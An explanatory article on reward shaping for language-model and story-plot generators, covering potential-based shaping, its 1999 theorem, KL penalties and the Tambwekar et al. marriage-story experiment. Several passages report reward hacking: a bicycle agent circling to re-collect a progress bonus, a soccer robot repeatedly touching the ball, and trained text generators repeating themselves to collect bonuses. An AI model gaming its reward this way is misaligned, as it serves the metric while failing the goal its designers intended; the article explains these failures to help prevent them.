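# Reward shaping for text generators: rewarding progress toward a goal and keeping the output natural

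## Text generation as a sequence of rewarded choices

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. When the program reaches its goal too rarely to learn from success alone, the designer adds smaller rewards for steps that seem to lead there. People who train language models use the technique for the same reason. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities that it recomputes at every step, and nothing in that procedure steers the text toward a particular ending.

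*Controllable Neural Story Plot Generation via Reward Shaping* (Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network that had learned from summaries of film plots and was then given the task of writing short stories that end in a marriage. Such a network sometimes writes a marriage, but only by coincidence. Reinforcement learning can shift its probabilities until it does so reliably, but it is difficult to do this while the stories still read like stories.

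### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning requires a task to be framed as a Markov decision process: a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for what state comes next, and a reward. Text generation fits this form easily. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action as the next token. The transition appends that token to the text. When the generator draws the end-of-text token, the episode ends and the generator receives the reward for the whole text. It receives zero for every earlier token.

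The action can also be larger than a token. Tambwekar and colleagues reduced each sentence to an "event" of four parts (subject, verb, object and one further noun), and each action chose a whole event. This requires far fewer choices. Generating a story of two hundred tokens token by token takes two hundred choices, while the marriage stories in their test set were about seven events long.

Appending a word to a sentence always gives the same longer sentence, whereas a robot that turns its wheels may slip, so the same action can take it to different places. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that this predictability lets researchers use mathematical tools made for deterministic processes. Researchers can also go back to any half-written story and have the generator finish it a hundred times, which is hard to arrange with a robot.

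The policy, written π, is the rule the generator uses to give each possible next choice a probability in each state. The probability of a whole story is the product of the probabilities of its choices. If a story consists of four choices with probabilities 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2, the generator has a 2% chance of writing it.

What training tries to raise is the return, the sum of rewards from a given moment onward:

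Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the choice at time t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. Suppose a wedding has a reward of 1 and every other event has a reward of 0. With γ = 0.9, a story that reaches the wedding at its sixth event has a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, counted from its first event, while a story that reaches it at the third event has a return of 0.9², or 0.81. Discounting therefore favours stories that reach the wedding sooner. With γ = 1, both stories have a return of 1. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives γ = 1 as the usual setting for language models.

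The value of a state is the expected return from it. When the only reward is 1 for a marriage and γ = 1, the value of a half-written story is the probability that the generator will end it with a marriage if it continues as it normally does.

Lambert also describes a simpler view, common in practice, that treats the entire text as a single action with no intermediate states. This simplification loses little when the reward comes only at the end. But a reward for progress must be given at some step, so shaping needs the step-by-step view.

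### How a reward changes the generator

The basic method for adjusting a policy is REINFORCE, which Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced for neural networks that make random choices. The generator writes a text, the designer's reward function scores it, and the network's parameters θ change according to

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

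for each action a taken in a state s. The last factor, the gradient, is the direction in which to move the parameters so that this action becomes more likely in this state. The return G sets how far to move, α is a small step size, and b is a baseline, typically an average of recent rewards. If the return beats the baseline the action becomes more probable, and if it falls short the action becomes less probable. The baseline leaves the average direction of the updates unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action; it is there to make them less noisy.

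For example, suppose that Anna and Tom have met at the harbour and fallen in love, and the generator has three possible last events for the story. The network gives each event a score, and each event's probability is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all three exponentiated scores. The gradient for the chosen event's score is 1 minus that event's probability, and the gradient for each other event's score is minus that event's probability. Say the generator samples "they marry" and receives a reward of 1, and the update uses no baseline and a step size of 1, which is far larger than a real run would use.

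| Last event | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| They marry | 0.20 | +0.80 | 0.46 |
| They quarrel | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.31 |
| Tom leaves town | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.23 |

After one rewarded wedding, the generator is more than twice as likely to choose a wedding again. If it had drawn "they quarrel" and earned 0, the multiplier would have been zero and the table would not have changed. With a baseline of 0.2, the multiplier would have been −0.2, and the quarrel would have lost a little probability to the other two events.

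When the reward arrives only at the end of a story and γ = 1, the same multiplier applies to every choice in the story. The sentence in which Anna buys a hat gets as much credit for the wedding as the sentence in which Tom proposes. The credit given to irrelevant sentences like the one about the hat averages out over many thousands of stories, but not over a few.

Most later work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a descendant of REINFORCE. PPO takes the ratio of each action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that generated the text, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. This allows several updates from one batch of texts without letting the policy change too much. A popular variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as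 the baseline.

### Sparse and dense rewards

All of this depends on the generator sometimes reaching the goal. Suppose it ends 1 story in 1,000 with a marriage. The chance that a batch of 64 stories contains no marriage is then 0.999⁶⁴, or about 0.94. In such a batch, every story earns 0 and the average is also 0, so the rewards don't favor any story over another. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows that in GRPO, when every sample in a group fails, the part of the update that comes from the reward is exactly zero. A fixed baseline above zero would not help, because it would push all 64 stories down by the same factor, however close each came to a marriage.

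The rate of 1 in 1,000 is hypothetical, chosen to illustrate the arithmetic. Tambwekar and colleagues' network ended 39.92% of its stories with the marriage verb before any reinforcement learning, helped by a training set of soap-opera plots and a rule that stopped each story as soon as the verb appeared. But rates near 1 in 1,000 can easily arise when a goal requires several correct choices in a row. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a model case of H steps in which the policy makes the right choice with probability ε each time, so the whole chain succeeds with probability ε^H. If ε is 0.5 and H is 10, the chain succeeds 1 time in 1,024.

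Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, met the problem when training a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic problems with a reward that checked the answer. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model got 0.08% of answers right. The chance that all eight answers in a group were wrong was 0.994, so a run of 200 steps would have used 6,400 groups to find about 40 with any signal. Putting three worked examples in the prompt raised accuracy before training to 18.3%, and about 80% of groups then had a signal. With this prompt, 200 steps of reinforcement learning took the model from just over 20% to 47% in one run and 50% in another.

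A model can still learn when success is rare, but the outcome depends heavily on luck. Hou also trained the model with only the question as its prompt. Its starting accuracy was 0.23%, so fewer than one of the 256 answers in each step was expected to be correct. Two runs that differed only in their random seed reached 8.9% and 1.3% after 80 steps, because the few answers that happened to be right early on determined what the model learned.

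Larger models have the same problem on harder tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model trained to repair bugs in real software. A series of fixes made the training run stable, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test, the average reward stayed flat, and the model gained no new ability to repair bugs. Each attempt also took around ten commands, and a single reward at the end could not show which of them mattered.

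A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere, while a dense reward gives feedback at many or all steps. Compare two failed stories from the marriage generator. In one, Anna and Tom meet, court and become engaged before Tom is lost at sea. In the other, Tom goes to sea in the opening line and never meets anyone. An outcome reward gives both stories 0. If the designer adds 0.1 each for a meeting, a courtship and an engagement, the first story scores 0.3 and the second still scores 0, so the reward can distinguish better stories from worse ones even in a batch with no weddings. The same effect appears in *From Imitation to Reward Discovery* (2026), where partial credit on simulated science tasks can separate attempts even when none fully succeeds.

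Dense rewards are one of several remedies. Hou used a better prompt, and Cai and colleagues had a stronger model supply worked solutions to a small number of problems near the edge of what the generator could solve. Across five models, the worked solutions raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary training on outcome rewards lowered it by 0.5 points. Better prompts and worked solutions make success more frequent without changing the reward. Reward shaping does change the reward, which creates a risk that the other two remedies do not carry to the same degree. If the goal is a story that reaches a wedding, a generator rewarded for engagements may write six engagements and no wedding. The classic safeguard is potential-based shaping, which rewards only the change in how promising the text looks.

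### Measuring distance from ordinary text

The sentences describing the six engagements are still readable. But because the updates are designed to increase the reward, they can also degrade grammar and sense if the reward doesn't account for them. To detect this, researchers keep a frozen copy of the generator from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. Its probabilities indicate what ordinary text looks like.

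Perplexity is the usual measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model. It is computed by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token, taking the N-th root for a text of N tokens, and inverting the result. If a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step. Replacing the last token with one of probability 1/2,048 raises the perplexity to 16.

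Researchers use the number in two ways that are easy to confuse. Tambwekar and colleagues measured how well each trained generator predicted unseen human-written plots, so a low number meant that the generator still modeled such plots well. Others run the reference model over the text that a trained generator writes, so a low number means that the text is predictable under the reference model. Predictable text can still be bad, since a sentence repeated over and over soon becomes very easy to predict.

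Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two sets of probabilities directly. For a policy π and a reference model ρ choosing from the same options,

KL(π ‖ ρ) = Σ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

where the sum runs over the options a. It is zero when the two agree everywhere and grows as they part. The harbour scene supplies an example. The reference model has probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for the three endings, and after one update the policy has 0.46, 0.31 and 0.23. With natural logarithms the divergence is about 0.17. If training went on until the policy gave the marriage 0.98 and each of the other endings 0.01, the divergence would be about 1.48.

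The order of the policy and the reference matters. Swapping them changes that last figure to 2.66, because the formula then gives heavy weight to the quarrels and departures that the policy now almost never produces. The divergence also adds up over a text, so an average of 0.05 per token comes to 10 over two hundred tokens. Designers often subtract a multiple of KL(π ‖ ρ), called the KL penalty, from the reward.

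Training a generator to write stories that lead to a wedding, without making the prose worse, raises three questions: how to score a half-written story for its progress toward that goal, how training on those scores changes the text, and how to keep the text natural as the scores rise.

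## When a reward for progress leaves the best policy unchanged

Bonuses for progress caused problems long before they were used with language models. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, earning the bonus again on every lap. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a talk on the 1999 paper of the same name, illustrates the problem with a simple example. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal, a step forward gives 2 and a step back still gives −1. An agent that moves back and forth gains 1 on each round trip and, given enough time, collects more reward than one that reaches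 the goal.

*Shaping* (Parr, 2024) describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The designers added a reward for getting the ball, and the robot "vibrated" against it, touching it repeatedly without trying to score.

### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus. In the form they recommend, the designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called the potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step from s to the next state s′:

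F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This addition leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The potential is meant to estimate how promising a state is, but the guarantee holds even if the estimate is poor. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, so the bonus adds 3 for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back. These cancel over a round trip, which still lowers the total reward by 2, as it did without the bonus.

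Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any added reward without this form can make a worse policy optimal in some task. A designer can still use other bonuses safely, but only by relying on facts about the particular task.

The proof that the form is safe takes a few lines. Suppose a text passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, where s₀ is the prompt and s_N is the finished text. The added rewards, discounted in the usual way, sum to

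[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does the term for every other state between the first and the last. A sum that collapses like this is said to telescope. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out what remains when an episode ends after N steps:

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

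The generator cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the prompt is fixed before it writes anything. It does influence Φ(s_N), so the designer has to set the potential of every finished text to zero. Shaping then shifts the return of every completion of a prompt by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which preserves the order of the completions and the gaps between their returns. As Klassen notes, a nearly optimal policy therefore remains nearly optimal.

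### A story that repeats itself

The marriage generator shows the difference between rewarding a potential and rewarding a change in it. In this example, γ = 1 and the prompt has a potential of 0.2. The potential rises to 0.5 after the sentence "Anna and Tom become engaged" and to 0.8 after "the guests arrive at the church", then drops to 0 at the end of the text. One story contains each sentence once. Another contains the engagement sentence five times in a row, and the potential stays at 0.5 during the repetition.

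| Added reward | Direct story | Story with five engagements |
|---|---|---|
| The potential itself | 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.3 | 5 × 0.5 + 0.8 + 0 = 3.3 |
| The change in potential | 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2 | 0.3 + 4 × 0 + 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.2 |

If the designer rewards the potential itself, repetition adds 2 points, twice the reward for a wedding. If the designer instead rewards the change in potential, the extra engagements add nothing, and each story's total is 0.2 below its outcome reward.

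The factor γ in F matters whenever the task discounts later rewards, but Parr remarks that people sometimes leave it out. If the return uses γ = 0.9 but the added reward uses plain differences, the direct story gets −0.08 and the repetitive one gets +0.05, because repetition delays the final loss of 0.8 and discounting shrinks it. For language models γ is usually 1, so leaving it out of F is harmless.

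Unlike a bicycle rider, a text generator can never return to an earlier state, because its state is everything written so far. Even a second engagement sentence leads to a new state. With γ = 1, a designer can therefore recast any set of step bonuses as changes in a potential by letting Φ be the running total of the bonuses earned so far. In the repetitive story, this total reaches 2.5 after the fifth engagement and 3.3 after the church. The bonuses can change which story is best only because the generator keeps the 3.3 when the story stops. Deducting the running total at the last token would remove that effect.

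### The potential at the end of the text

Grześ gives a small example of how a nonzero final potential can change the best policy. A learner must choose between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the learner does better by choosing the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. This problem would not arise in a task with only one possible final state, but in text generation every finished text is a different final state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) restates zero potential at all terminal states as the only requirement on the potential in episodes of finite length.

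This requirement removes a useful distinction between failed stories. In a batch with no weddings, bonuses of 0.1 each for a meeting, a courtship and an engagement could give a story with all three events 0.3 more than a story with none. The exact potential-based form subtracts that 0.3 at the last token, so all failed stories have the same total again.

Milestone bonuses that the generator gets to keep can change which successful story is best. A story in which the couple elope in the opening line earns 1, while one in which they pass all three milestones before marrying earns 1.3, even though the outcome reward is the same for both. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between a bonus paid only once, which cannot accumulate but can still change which course of action is preferred, and a bonus paid at every step, which can also favour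 longer episodes.

*Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) breaks a reference solution into intermediate results and rewards each segment of the generator's work for the number of new results it reaches. This matches potential-based shaping in the middle of a text. At the end, however, the method deliberately lets a failed attempt keep the credit it has earned, because on long tasks there may be no successes to learn from. In one of the paper's simulations, outcome rewards alone needed more than 12 million samples to produce a single success.

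To protect the original goal, Fu and colleagues count every intermediate result as reached once the generator reaches the final answer, even if it took a different route. With n results, a success therefore always earns n, and no failure can earn more. They prove that this reward and the outcome reward have the same best policies, provided that some policy reaches the goal with certainty.

That proviso is the kind of further assumption the 1999 theorem requires. Suppose that n is 10 and a generator has only two strategies. A bold one reaches the answer 30% of the time and otherwise reaches nothing, for an average progress reward of 3. A cautious one always reaches eight intermediate results but never the answer, for an average of 8. The progress reward therefore favours the cautious strategy, although the outcome reward favours the bold one. For a problem with a known answer, some possible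 policy writes that answer every time, so the assumption holds in theory, but it is less certain to hold for the policies a particular network can learn.

### A starting guess that training overwrites

If exact shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, its benefit must come from faster learning. Q-learning keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate the future reward of taking each action in each state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a Q-learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that learns without them but starts with Φ(s) added to every Q-value for state s, and showed that the two make identical updates when given the same experience.

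The step from the engagement to the church shows why. Suppose all of the shaped learner's Q-values start at 0. It receives a reward of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for the step, so its prediction error is 0.3, and it raises its estimate in proportion to that error. The other learner receives no reward, but its estimate was 0.5 after the engagement and is 0.8 at the church, so its prediction error is also 0.3. The two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as those probabilities depend only on the differences between the Q-values in a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of those values doesn't change the differences. Wiewiora points out that almost every action-selection rule in common use meets this condition.

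Shaping of this kind therefore works like a first guess about which states are promising, which experience later corrects. The ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy. With that potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and every mistake has a negative value, so the learner can detect a mistake before the end. A poor guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that when Q-values start too low, the time needed to find the goal even once can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

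Language models are more often trained with REINFORCE and its descendants, where the potential acts as a baseline that varies from state to state. By the same telescoping, the shaped return from a state s is G − Φ(s), so Φ(s) takes the place of the baseline b in the REINFORCE update. Like any baseline that doesn't depend on the action chosen, it affects only how noisy the updates are.

Basic GRPO benefits even less from this kind of shaping. It gives every token in a text the same score, and the constant that shaping adds to every text's total reward cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. A group of 64 failed stories that provided no training signal before shaping still provides none afterwards.

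Methods that estimate the value of unfinished texts, as PPO usually does, can credit the arrival at the church before the story is over, so a good potential can speed up their learning. The gains vary widely. Ng and colleagues reported that learning took substantially less time on small grid mazes. In one maze, Klassen recounts, the learner had to collect four flags in order before reaching the goal, and each flag raised the potential by a fifth of the estimated length of the journey, much like a milestone in a plot. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, which tested the method on a humanoid robot, found that learning was only marginally faster. But the potential-based rewards tolerated changes of scale much better than ordinary bonuses, which fits the theorem, since doubling Φ gives another valid potential.

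### With a KL penalty

A designer who also subtracts a KL penalty no longer wants the single highest-scoring text. The best policy is now a spread of probabilities, a compromise between the reward and the reference model ρ. For a prompt x and a completion y, it is

π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. If potential-based shaping subtracts 0.2 from the reward of every completion, each term is multiplied by exp(−0.2/β), Z(x) shrinks by the same factor, and every probability stays where it was. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the result token by token: rewards that differ only by a change in potential have the same optimal policy under the penalty.

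A bonus of another form can outweigh the penalty. Suppose that the reference model finds the story with five engagements a million times less likely than the direct one, that both end in a wedding, and that β is 0.1. Exact shaping leaves that ratio unchanged. If the designer uses the potential itself as the bonus, the repetitive story gains 2 points, which multiplies its relative probability by exp(20), or about 485 million. It is then about 485 times more likely than the direct story under the best policy.

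Exact potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so if the best policy writes unnatural text, the cause is either the goal reward or a bonus of some other form. A goal reward of 1 for any text that contains a wedding scores a garbled wedding scene the same as a well-written one, and exact shaping preserves that tie. With other forms of bonus, trained models have learned to collect the bonus by repeating themselves.

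### Where the guarantee stops

These results concern the best policy, and a training run may stop well short of it. Exact shaping preserves the order of all policies, so it also preserves the best one that a limited network can represent. But a network that learns from samples, with approximate value estimates, may end up with a different policy, and shaping can affect which one. Two runs with different potentials can produce quite different generators after 200 updates.

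The guarantee also fails if the update uses only the immediate reward of each step. Suppose a quarrel between Anna and Tom after their engagement lowers the potential from 0.5 to 0.3 but leads to a reconciliation and a wedding. The full return includes the later steps, which recover the lost 0.2. An update that uses only the quarrel's immediate reward of −0.2 makes quarrels less likely, even when they lead to a good outcome. The model then learns to raise the potential at each step, so any flaw in the potential distorts what it learns to write.

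Sources differ on whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that it does. *Length Value Model* (2026), which considers a potential built from predictions of a text's length, warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the policy, and prefers a fixed one. These positions are largely compatible, because the sum still telescopes if the number added on entering a state equals the number subtracted on leaving it. Revising the potential only between batches of texts meets that condition. If the the potential is revised halfway through a text, the designer has to keep the old number for the state the text is in.

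Bonuses that aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged can still work very well. Wang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions for small grid worlds, without requiring them to be potential-based. In a task where the learner had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal, success rose from 2.3% with no shaping to 97.6% after the language model revised its rewards in response to diagnostics. In another task, where the learner had to cross a gap in a strip of lava, the language model's first attempt at rewards lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

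### Other things called reward shaping

Many recent papers use "reward shaping" for any adjustment to a reward, whether or not it relates to progress. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for writing stories in which one language model judges pairs of story continuations and its verdicts then guide the training of another. The paper uses "entropy-based reward shaping" to train the judge. A correct verdict receives 1 and a wrong one −1, and the method scales these rewards by the judge's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of its output. It multiplies the reward for a correct verdict by 1.5 if the judge was uncertain and by 0.5 if it was confident. It multiplies the penalty for a wrong verdict by 1.5 if the judge was confident and leaves it unchanged if the judge was uncertain.

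The multipliers are meant to concentrate training on what the judge has not yet mastered. Partial text receives no credit for approaching a goal, and the multipliers are not changes in a potential, so the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. A right verdict still always earns more than a wrong one, but a right verdict given with low confidence earns three times as much as one given with high confidence, a preference absent from the original reward.

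Chu (2026) presents a more closely related method, MeRLa, as potential-based in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A small network learns a shaping function from 64 auxiliary tasks. The designer then freezes the network and adds its output to an ordinary learned reward. For an eight-billion-parameter model trained by GRPO, adding this output raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction-following, from 84.3% to 90.8%, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 44.5% to 53.4%.

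Chu argues that the shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged because its sum telescopes to depend only on the first and last states. But the last state is the finished answer, and Chu does not set its potential to zero. With γ = 1, the shaping rewards therefore sum to a score for the answer minus a constant for the prompt. The network is also trained partly to score preferred answers above rejected ones, which an exactly potential-based reward cannot do for two answers to the same prompt. MeRLa's gains may be real improvements in the reward, but the theorem does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

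## Progress estimated from a collection of stories

The potentials of 0.5 for an engagement and 0.8 for the guests' arrival at the church were made up, but a designer needs such a number for every turn a plot might take. Tambwekar, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2018), in *Controllable Neural Story Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, got their numbers by counting. They went through a collection of film plots, worked out which verbs tend to come shortly before the goal, and rewarded their generator for using those verbs. Their goal was a character falling in love, and the version they published in 2019 added a second goal, a marriage.

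### Turning sentences into events

Counting only works for things that repeat, and sentences hardly ever do. In *Event Representations for Automated Story Generation with Deep Neural Nets*, Martin, Ammanabrolu and colleagues (2017) give the example of a sentence about an old ranch-hand who travels from Patagonia to Buenos Aires with news of his daughter's death. It occurs once in their 42,170 plot summaries, so a network has only one example of what might come before or after it. They therefore reduced sentences to the four-part events that Tambwekar and colleagues later used.

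They also made the words more general. They replaced each noun with the category two levels above it in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general, so "car" became "self-propelled vehicle". They replaced each verb with its class in VerbNet, a dictionary that groups verbs by meaning and grammar, so "arrived" became escape-51.1. People's names became numbered tags.

Turning a sentence into an event loses a lot of its meaning. Martin and colleagues give the example of an event made up of a relative, the verb class "characterize", a male and a feeling. It could stand for a sentence in which a brother praises a boy for his empathy, but it came from one in which an uncle regards someone with disgust.

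The goal is equally imprecise, because a story reaches it whenever the verb in its last event belongs to a given class. Tambwekar and colleagues used the class *admire-31.2* for falling in love and *marry-36.2* for getting married. VerbNet's *admire-31.2* includes "adore" and "cherish", but also "detest", "loathe" and "resent". The University of Rochester's *marry-36.2* lists "hug", "kiss" and "divorce" beside "marry", so a story that ends in a divorce counts as reaching the marriage goal. In a sample plot from the study, the people who translated the events into English wrote a *marry-36.2* event as "They hugged". The same plot reached the falling-in-love goal when unnamed characters adored a party.

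Tambwekar and colleagues kept a group of romances resembling soap operas from the plot summaries, about 34,000 events, and set aside a tenth of them for testing. Before any reinforcement learning, their network learned to predict each event from only the one before it. Unlike a generator that reads the whole text, it could return to an earlier state, and the researchers note that without further training it sometimes meandered and repeated itself.

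### Scoring a verb by what follows it

Given a goal verb g, each verb v has two scores. One measures how close v usually comes to the goal:

r₁(v) = log Σ (lₛ − dₛ(v, g))

The sum runs over the stories s in which v occurs before g. The length of the story in events is lₛ, and dₛ is the number of events between v and g, so a verb near the goal adds more to the sum than a distant one. Tambwekar and colleagues print the formula without the brackets. The brackets come from Alabdulkarim, Li and colleagues (2021), who reused the reward in *Goal-Directed Story Generation*.

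The other score measures how often v leads to the goal at all:

r₂(v) = log(k / N)

Here N is the number of times v occurs in the collection and k is the number of times it occurs before g. The reward for event v is R(v) = α · r₁(v) · r₂(v), where the constant α normalizes the rewards.

r₁ adds up distances rather than averaging them, so a verb that appears in many stories can score well even when it tends to come some way before the goal. With "admire" as the goal, Tambwekar and colleagues report a reward of 0.8733 for "marry", which comes before "admire" in many stories. They report 0.1856 for "risk", which comes directly before "admire" in one story but doesn't appear with it in any other.

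As an invented example of how the formula behaves, suppose every story has ten events and the goal is falling in love. "Meet" occurs in 100 stories and comes before the goal in 50 of them, with two events in between. "Leave" occurs in 50 stories and comes before the goal in 20 of them, with seven events in between. "Meet" should have the higher reward because it comes closer to the goal and leads to it more often.

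| | Meet | Leave |
|---|---|---|
| r₁ | log(50 × 8) = 5.99 | log(20 × 3) = 4.09 |
| r₂ | log(50/100) = −0.69 | log(20/50) = −0.92 |
| r₁ × r₂ | −4.15 | −3.75 |
| Product if each score is first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Multiplying the scores as printed puts "leave" ahead. The fraction k/N can't exceed 1, so its logarithm is zero or negative, while r₁ is always positive. The product is therefore never positive, and it becomes more negative as a verb gets closer to the goal.

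The choice of α doesn't fix this. Alabdulkarim and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the number of verbs, which is positive and so doesn't change the verbs' order. A negative α would rank "meet" above "leave", but it would also favour verbs that rarely lead to the goal. If "meet" occurred 5,000 times and preceded the goal only 50 times, its product would be −27.6, and a negative α would give it a much higher reward than before.

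Rescaling the two scores separately before multiplying them works. The last row of the table assumes r₁ runs from 0 to 7 across all the verbs and r₂ from −5 to 0. The rewards Tambwekar and colleagues report are positive, so they must have rescaled something or changed a sign, but they write only that they normalized the rewards across all verbs. Anyone who rebuilds the reward from the formula alone should check the order of the verbs before training.

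Even when the order is right, the score is a rough guide to progress. It depends only on the event's verb, so Anna meeting her dentist scores the same as Anna meeting Tom.

### Why the generator would jump to the ending

During training, the network took events from the human-written plots as input and wrote a next event for each. The update then moved its parameters in the direction

R(v′) ∇ log P(e′ | e)

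where e is the input event, e′ is the event that the network wrote and v′ is the verb in e′. This is REINFORCE with the reward for a single event in place of the return. Every event has a score whether or not the story ever arrives at the goal, but nothing later in the story affects the update.

With such an update, the best choice after any event is the verb with the highest score, and verbs found close to the goal score highest, so the reward does not favour a gradual approach. A generator that maximizes the reward writes that Anna meets Tom and, in the next event, that she adores him, which ends the story. Alabdulkarim and colleagues describe this as skipping to the end of the story in a single continuation.

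Summing the rewards over the whole story would have rewarded the generator for delaying the ending. If a courtship event is worth 0.8 and the goal is worth 1, fourteen courtship events are worth 11.2 in total.

Tambwekar and colleagues prevented the jump by restricting the choice of verb. They sorted the verbs by reward and divided them into clusters using Jenks natural breaks, a method from map-making that sets boundaries so that the values within each cluster are close together. The network had to pick its next verb from the cluster one step nearer the goal than the input verb's cluster, but it could choose the subject, object and modifier freely.

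Suppose there are four clusters, with "leave" in the lowest, "meet" in the second, "marry" in the third and "admire" in the highest. After Tom leaves town, the network can write that he meets someone, but not that he admires her. A story that starts in the lowest cluster needs at least three more events to reach the goal. The clusters slow the story down because it can't skip one, and they move it forward at every step because the network can't choose a verb from the same cluster or a lower one.

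The printed update takes a larger step for an improbable event than for a probable one with the same reward, although the paper argues that the update also protects coherence by taking a smaller step for improbable events, even when their reward is high. When the network picks an event, that event's score rises by the reward times 1 minus its probability, as in the harbour example, so the score rises more for an event with a probability of 0.01 than for one with a probability of 0.5. Ordinary sampling gives coherence some protection because the network seldom draws improbable events, but the restriction to one cluster weakens this protection by making the network draw verbs it otherwise would not.

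### The reward and the 1999 theorem

Tambwekar and colleagues cite the 1999 paper on shaping, but its theorem does not cover their reward. The theorem applies to rewards that equal a change in potential and are added to a goal reward. Their reward depends instead on the verb that the story has reached, and it replaces the goal reward, with no separate term for reaching the goal.

Rewarding the change in potential instead would not by itself have stopped the jump. If the designer subtracts the current verb's score from the next verb's score, the current verb's score is only a baseline in a one-step update, so the verb with the highest score is still the best choice.

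To get the theorem's guarantee, the designers would also have had to restore the goal reward and add up the rewards over the whole story. The verb scores would then have cancelled out, and the network would have learned mainly from whether it reached the goal. That might have worked, although the designers introduced shaping because they expected the goal reward to be too sparse. Before reinforcement learning, the network already reached the goal in more than a third of its stories, so even a small batch would have contained plenty of successes. The designers did not train a network on the goal reward alone, so it's unclear how much the verb scores contributed beyond a plain reward for success.

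### How often the stories reached the goal

The experiment compared three networks. The baseline trained for 200 passes through the training plots, learning only to predict the next event. The other two started from the baseline and trained for 200 more passes with the verb reward, one with the restriction to the next cluster and one without it. Tambwekar and colleagues started a new story from every event in the test plots and stopped each story when it reached the goal verb, produced an end-of-story token or ran to 15 lines. They applied the same stopping rules to the human-written test plots.

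| Goal | Source of stories | Goal reached | Perplexity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admire | Test plots | 20.30% | – | 7.59 |
| Admire | Baseline | 35.52% | 48.06 | 7.11 |
| Admire | Reward without clusters | 15.82% | 5.73 | 7.32 |
| Admire | Reward with clusters | 94.29% | 7.61 | 4.90 |
| Marry | Test plots | 24.64% | – | 7.37 |
| Marry | Baseline | 39.92% | 48.06 | 6.94 |
| Marry | Reward without clusters | 24.05% | 9.78 | 7.38 |
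| Marry | Reward with clusters | 93.35% | 7.05 | 5.76 |

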